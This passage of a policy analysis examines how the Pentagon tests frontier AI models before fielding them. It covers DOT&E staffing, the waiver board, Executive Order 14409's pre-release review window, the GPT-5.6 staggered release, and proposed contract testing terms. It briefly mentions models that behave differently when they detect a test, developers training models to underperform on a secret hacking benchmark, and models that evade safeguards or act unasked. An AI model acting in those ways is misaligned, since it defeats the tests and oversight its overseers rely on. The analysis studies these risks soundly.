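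Hegseth defends the trade openly. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year, and in November 2025 he said he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The idea is that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops don't have to fight with old equipment. This makes sense if a bad purchase fails before it reaches combat, but a fault that nobody has found by then becomes an operational risk.

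The F-35 programme's test team planned nine cybersecurity tests in fiscal 2025 but carried out three. DOT&E attributed the shortfall mainly to staff leaving the team, and also to the programme office's funding priorities.

A separate office oversees the responsible use of AI, but it has been small too. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that it began building clearer testing procedures that spring, then lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order. They conclude that nobody in the Pentagon can independently test generative AI at the scale the department needs.

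### What has the waiver board changed?

The Pentagon has not published a list of the requirements that the Barrier Removal Board has waived, and there is no public record of the board cancelling a test of an AI model. When Hegseth announced the board's powers in January 2026, he said that obstacles in test and evaluation now counted as "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

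By law, DOT&E must approve the operational test plans of major weapons programmes, and the board can't waive that requirement. Testing of AI models is less protected because the Pentagon has bought many of them through prototype deals or inside other companies' products. Some experimental and research contracts may not require test and evaluation at all. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that the CDAO's frontier AI projects needed test and evaluation anyway, because the office had said the projects would address critical national security challenges.

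The board may have had its greatest effect on security approvals, which are the slowest known step. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, puts a typical authorization to operate at three to six months or longer. Kane and Chaudhry say one can take 12 to 18 months and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported less than six. ChatGPT Mil launched between six and seven months after work on it started.

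By any of these figures, a new system can't complete a full review in 30 days. A vendor could meet the target if officials treated its new model as an update to a system they had already approved. That would be reasonable for security, since the servers and user accounts stay the same. But it wouldn't show whether the new model gives worse answers than the old one.

Courtney mainly criticises the board for dealing with obstacles one at a time, after they have arisen. A standing arrangement for accepting another service's approval would save more time. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of some old barriers but point out that the board can't fix a shortage of people. An engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance before starting useful work.

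On 23 October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which is meant to speed up its accreditation of vendors' software, and it plans to have frontier models help with the security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). If this works, testers will have more time to check accuracy and behaviour, which a security scan doesn't cover.

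### How can the military test a language model?

The Pentagon's 2024 DOT&E manual for testing systems that contain AI, DoDM 5000.101, requires the government to test a system on data that the contractor did not use for training. Otherwise, a model can score well because the answers were in its training data. This separation is hard to guarantee for a frontier model, since developers train on very large collections of text and rarely publish a full list of their contents. Testing on classified material partly solves the problem, because a developer is unlikely to have trained its public model on it.

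Testers can then build an "assurance case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular set of uses. For a tool that summarises intelligence reports, they might show how often it leaves out an important fact, whether a planted document can distort its summaries, and how often analysts catch its errors. The argument would cover only that use, so the testers would need new evidence if a unit wanted to use the same model to choose targets.

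Courtney found that each service sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force has approved a tool for predicting engine faults, the Navy may ignore the Air Force's test results and restart testing before using the tool on ships. Some repetition is sensible because the conditions differ, but the services could agree on sample sizes and test methods in advance.

Testing people together with a model is harder than testing the model alone. The Federation of American Scientists describes a Pentagon research programme on air combat in which expert pilots often overrode an AI agent too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Office staff may make the opposite mistake and trust a fluent chatbot too much. Benchmarking the model alone would not reveal either problem.

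The best public comparison of a military AI system with people is now two years old. In 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The test measured object recognition, so it provides little evidence of how well a language model writes or reasons. Testers could still use the same method for a language model by giving it and human analysts the same task, with known answers, and comparing their errors. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has no independent means of checking whether the gap between Maven and human analysts has narrowed.

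In February 2024 the Pentagon also began a pilot with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI models, to develop ways to evaluate them. The Federation of American Scientists considered such pilots a good start but too narrow and too dependent on vendors. It found no agreement on how often the military should retest a model after fielding it.

The model the military uses may change every month or two. The cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model, but the public doesn't know how thoroughly. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that vendors provide. If so, the developer's own tests remain the main check on a model's abilities and behaviour, and the military can't be counted on to find what those tests missed.

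Congress tried to change this in the defence act for fiscal 2026. The act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, some of which require the Pentagon to set standards for its use (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). It provided for a team to assess AI models, a protected environment for testing them and a steering committee of senior officials. Kane and Chaudhry reported that none of the three existed by August 2026, although their deadlines had passed.

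### Can feedback from users replace earlier tests?

Kane and Chaudhry oppose the 30-day target mainly because they doubt that the Pentagon can test frontier models adequately. A system that does one job can be tested at length and then used for years, but a frontier model does many jobs and is replaced within months, so the Pentagon needs to test more often and more broadly. They argue that it lacks the engineers, computing power, data, evaluation methods and fast security approvals to do so, and a deadline makes the model arrive sooner without providing any of these.

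They overstate the target by calling it a requirement and attributing a one-month mandate to Memorandum 11, but the argument about capacity doesn't depend on the exact number of days, because an office that can't test a model properly in 30 days may not manage it in 90 either.

Officials answer that a single large test before fielding is the wrong approach for software. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes combining results from contractors' tests, government tests and early use by troops. DOT&E also wants companies to build diagnostic tools into their software so that faults show up sooner. Hegseth similarly wants feedback from operators within days. GAO's advice to test in repeated rounds is consistent with this, though GAO would add user feedback to testing and involve testers earlier.

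Some support for this comes from before Hegseth's time. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025), written by two former Pentagon officials, describes a command-and-control programme in which troops worked directly with engineers. The programme produced a first usable version in 18 months and reached forces around the world six months later. Plumb and Horowitz think the Pentagon already has safeguards against catastrophic risks and that slow adoption is the bigger danger. Plumb used to run the office that led the programme, so she has a reason to rate it highly, but it is still a useful example of fast delivery without a 30-day deadline.

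Learning from use depends on people noticing errors and reporting them. F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. DOT&E found that pilots had historically underreported these restarts and that the maintenance system could not log them automatically, so the reliability figures left some out. If trained test and combat pilots don't always report an obvious failure, an analyst is even less likely to report a plausible but wrong summary.

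Someone also has to collect reports of faults. Anthropic can't see what military users ask Claude Gov, so it can fix only the faults the Pentagon tells it about. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct during the war on Iran. The Pentagon learns very little from using Maven in thousands of strikes if it doesn't check the identifications afterwards.

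Feedback also comes too late for the people harmed by the first error. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them. Kane and Chaudhry cite the case to warn against fielding systems before anyone has mapped how they fail. They also note that the Patriot had been tested for decades, so the case equally shows that long testing can miss the conditions that matter. No published finding links the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to inadequate testing. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error.

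The Pentagon can reasonably rely on feedback for much of its office work, but for targeting it needs to know the error rate beforehand.

### How much does the weapons record say about AI models?

The lessons about people and organisations carry over best to AI models. Managers make optimistic plans whether they are buying a fighter jet or a chatbot, and a test team that loses its specialists will run fewer tests of either. Software updates can break existing functions in both, and officials can approve either over a tester's objections.

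The Pentagon may have to take hundreds of F-35s apart to correct a hardware fault discovered late, but it can replace a faulty AI model on its servers or switch back to an older one. This makes early fielding less risky for AI than for aircraft, provided that someone notices the fault and the old model is still available.

AI testers can also collect far more data than F-35 testers, who need eight working aircraft for most missions. The F-35 programme has to set aside about 12 to be sure of having eight. With enough computing power, a team can give a language model thousands of questions in an afternoon. Commercial users also find faults in AI models, often before the military has the model, while the F-35 has no commercial users.

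On the other hand, testers know much better what an F-35 is supposed to do than what a frontier model is supposed to do. The Pentagon wrote the aircraft's requirements and can build tests around a list of missions. A frontier model has no such list, and users will think of tasks that no tester tried. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem aircraft testers don't have.

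Errors by Claude would also cause harm less directly than a faulty missile, which can kill someone by itself. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of existing military software and had no direct connection to weapons. Someone would first have to believe a wrong answer and act on it. How much protection this gives depends on how long that person has to check the answer.

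Cheap drones are also a poor guide to AI models because a commander can plan to lose some drones, and if one has a loose wire, the others may still work. Every user of an AI model gets the same model, so a fault that testers miss can affect thousands of offices on the same day.

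## Can a military buyer give developers more time to test?

The US government can delay a release as well as speed one up. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and federal experts did extra testing before the public launch two weeks later. But the officials acted as security reviewers, not as customers. The Pentagon could use a purchase contract to guarantee a developer time for testing, but it has apparently never done so.

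### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Newsday (2026) reported that he had postponed the signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Most of the order concerns defending computer networks against hackers, but Section 3 creates a way for the government to examine new AI models before their release.

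First, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several civilian agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking, and set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models have crossed it and are "covered frontier models". The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a military official makes this decision.

The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. In Trump's text, the 30 days run up to the release to partners, although many summaries count them back from the public launch. If partners got the model two weeks before the public, the government could have it up to 44 days before the public.

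The 30 days are a maximum, so the reviewers have no guaranteed time. A developer that gave the government three days would still comply with the order. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the draft would have made the review mandatory. The signed order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

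However, companies can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, warning that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A company can only refuse to hand over its model. The NSA would presumably struggle to test a model before launch without the developer's help, so a company that refused might not receive its label until customers were already using the model.

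### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

In late June, before officials had finished the new framework, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to the hacking skills that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April.

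OpenAI planned to begin with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began.

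Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). It is unclear whether the changes were, for example, repairs to the model's safeguards or new rules about who could use it.

This is the best evidence that government pressure can add testing before a public release. The gain was modest, since it was only 13 days and some customers already had the model, but that is nearly twice as long as METR had with GPT-4.5.

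David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that restricting access could undercut the president's strategy for winning the global AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic, Meta and Chinese developers, none of which had to wait for GPT-5.6's review. A short delay hurts a company more when its competitors don't face the same delay.

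### The framework since August

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed companies the final version at a meeting on 4 August. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have largely had to work from memory, Axios reported in September.

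Most public information about the framework comes from people who spoke to Axios anonymously. They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they planned to release.

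The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but it is unclear how many have used it. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the meeting, so a full review under the finished framework was just possible. There is no public confirmation that one took place.

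In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the label. Secrecy is harder to justify for basic rules, such as who reviews a model and when the 30 days begin.

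Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the framework as "de facto" licensing and asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it discourages such sharing, developers would gain a review by the NSA but lose one by the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested their models for years. The institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, but nobody has shown that the framework was the reason.

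### Does the window add testing time?

A government review may not delay a launch at all if the developer lets officials examine the model while its own staff are still testing it. The delay depends on how early the developer has a near-final version. METR received its first snapshot of GPT-5 28 days before launch, so a 30-day review starting that day would have delayed the launch by two days. Apollo Research received its first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 only 12 days before launch, so the same review would have caused an 18-day delay. The real delays would probably have been longer, because officials want near-final versions and the first snapshots given to outsiders are often earlier ones.

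The window therefore affects hasty developers most. In the illustrative model of when to stop testing, testing for 30 days instead of 7 cuts the share of flaws missed from 89% to 61%. A company that had planned a one-week test could keep testing for the rest of the month. The extra tests would cost little beyond wages and computing, since the company couldn't launch during that time anyway. A developer that already tests for 180 days could fit the whole review into its schedule and would gain no time.

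The order does not require developers to use the wait for testing. A developer could finish its tests, hand over the model and assign the testers to the next one. The government's benchmark also measures only hacking, so federal reviewers could spend a month on a model without learning whether it invents facts in intelligence summaries.

The order doesn't set aside any time for testing a government variant either. A developer might give the NSA the public version in May, release it in June and then loosen its safeguards for the Pentagon in a week.

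The review could still make the Pentagon's 30-day rule easier to meet. The NSA helps check the security of the Pentagon's AI systems, so it might use what it learns before a model's release to prepare for fielding. That would give the military up to 60 days with a model instead of 30. But developers hand over their models on terms that limit how the government may use and disclose them. It is unclear whether NSA reviewers may pass their findings to the officials who approve systems.

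### Can a company that wants contracts refuse?

A military buyer can legally give developers more time to test. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the AI executive order as "voluntary in form". *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider leaving up to 30 days for government access in their release schedules.

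OpenAI had good reason to agree to a limited release, because export restrictions had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about two weeks earlier. OpenAI's executives pointed out that the voluntary framework didn't exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Altman told the government that a limited release was not the company's "preferred long term model". The Information reported that he told staff it was the best way to release GPT-5.6 widely as soon as possible, which suggests he thought refusing would cause a longer delay.

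This doesn't show that OpenAI agreed in order to protect its Pentagon contracts. Trump's order does not mention contracts, and the export restrictions on Anthropic threatened commercial sales, which are worth far more. But a company that depended on defence work would have an additional reason to cooperate, because companies can lose contracts for repeatedly acting against the policies in Memorandum 11, one of which is "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". A company could argue that declining a voluntary review doesn't violate that policy, but few would want to argue that in court after what happened to Anthropic.

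Developers therefore risk losing a buyer to another supplier if they deliver a model late, and risk objections from the White House if they deliver it before officials have examined it. They can meet both demands by starting early, but that would be much harder for a small company with one testing team than for OpenAI.

### Testing clauses, a Senate bill and the White House accord

Besides calling for rigour in general, Trump used Memorandum 11 to tell officials to plan an "AI test range" for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The NSA and the director of national intelligence had to draft standard test methods, and the agencies had to develop a joint strategy for managing AI risks. The White House also wanted willing companies to join the government in red-teaming exercises to protect their most advanced technology.

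Standard test methods could save developers time, because a company wouldn't have to repeat an accepted test for each agency. A test range could provide the realistic missions that developers lack. But Trump set no minimum test period. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it", and the Pentagon is short of those means because it has lost many of its testers.

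The memorandum allows exceptions to its rule on ending contracts, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", a ground that has received little attention. The Pentagon could in principle use this exception to keep testing a banned company's models, which would at least let it compare them with their replacements.

Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill in October 2026 that deals mainly with models the Pentagon already uses. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who can access their models' inner workings, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have to certify at least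 every 90 days that this information was still accurate.

The companies would also have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. The seven days would start when the company discovered that the problem was "material", which gives it some room to choose the start date.

The bill could encourage companies to test more before delivery, though it would not set aside any time for this. A company could quietly fix a fault it found before delivery, but would have to report a later one to its customer. But this reporting requirement could also lead companies to look less hard for faults after delivery. The $100 million threshold would exclude smaller suppliers, which may have the least experience of safety testing.

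The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers the developers' own controls. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check the controls. They also promised an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

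On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for these promises. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. This avoids rushing them, but it also means that a developer can release several models before the first audit is complete.

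Auditing a company's controls once a year is a different job from testing a particular model before launch. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai would benefit from stricter rules because she runs a company that sells accredited AI audits.

Of the eight companies on the Pentagon's list of suppliers for classified networks in May, four signed the accord and four did not: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection. Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon board that removes obstacles to AI adoption, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates. He is therefore well placed to make audits a condition of Pentagon contracts, but there is no sign that he has.

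### What a contract could require

A contract could protect testing more directly than any of these measures, because the Pentagon could make payment and delivery depend on the testing. Five possible contract terms differ mainly in how long they would delay users' access to a new model.

| Contract term | Main cost | Delay for military users |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum test period for each government variant | Staff and computing for every new version | Up to 28 days, or none if the developer starts before the public release |
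| A 30-day clock that starts when testing is complete | The Pentagon loses control of the delivery date | No limit, unless the contract adds one |
| Separate approval for riskier uses | Officials must classify uses and support two models at once | None for office work; weeks or months for targeting |
| Access for cleared outside evaluators | Clearances, secure computers and fees | A few weeks, if the evaluators already have clearances |
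| Payment for test results | Public money | None by itself |

A military buyer could base a minimum period on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives evaluators at least 20 business days. That is 28 calendar days, almost the same as the American review window, which is the maximum time allowed for the government.

If a developer began a 28-day test of its variant on the day of public release, the 30-day rule would leave the military two days for everything else. To avoid this, the developer would have to begin about a month before the launch, when the public version might still be changing. Officials could reasonably object that a month is too long for a variant that runs on different servers but is otherwise the same. The contract could require the full period when the developer has trained the model further, and a short comparison test when it has changed only the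 hosting. It should also list the tests, because a developer could otherwise let three weeks pass without testing the variant.

It would be simpler for the Pentagon to count its 30 days from the day a developer certifies that it has finished testing the variant. A careful developer would then lose nothing by testing for another week. A slow or understaffed company could take six months and still count as on time, but a final deadline, such as 90 days after the public release, would prevent that. To look fast, companies might also certify too early, so they should have to state which planned tests they had dropped.

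Approving a model separately for each use would do the most to match the amount of testing to the danger. The Pentagon could let staff use a new model for travel claims and drafting within 30 days, then require more evidence before analysts used it for intelligence and still more before anyone used it to choose targets. This could delay the most valuable uses, perhaps during a war, but the people doing that work would keep the older model in the meantime, so they would lose only the new model's improvements. Officials could make an exception if the new model fixed a dangerous fault in the old one.

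This approach is hard to enforce with a general-purpose tool, because an officer can paste a list of possible targets into a chatbot approved for office work. The Pentagon would need technical blocks or monitoring as well as rules, and overly strict blocks would bring back the refusals that military users complain about.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

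The same centres could test government variants. The federation acknowledges that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable. The centres' independence is a bigger problem than the proposal suggests, because the Pentagon pays for much of their work and also wants its models quickly. Groups such as METR would be more independent of the Pentagon, but they would need security clearances well before any model arrived.

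The Pentagon could also pay for test results as a separate product. Under the assumptions used earlier, delaying a public release cost Anthropic about $2.6 million a day in March 2026, so 28 more days would have cost about $73 million, nearly three-quarters of the most it could earn in a year from its 2025 Pentagon award. But delaying just the government variant puts only military revenue at risk. Even if Anthropic had earned nothing from the award during those 28 days, it would have lost less than $8 million.

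The Pentagon can therefore afford more time to test its own variants, but it has much less power to buy more testing time before public releases. It would have to pay the same amount whether the results were good or bad, because a bonus for passing would encourage easy tests. Testing a variant that no other customer will use would mainly benefit the military, which weakens the objection taxpayers might have to paying companies for work the companies ought to do anyway.

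No law requires any of these terms, so Pentagon officials could waive them when a model was late. Congress could prevent that by writing a minimum test period into the annual defence act, but the Pentagon has already missed the previous act's deadlines on AI testing.
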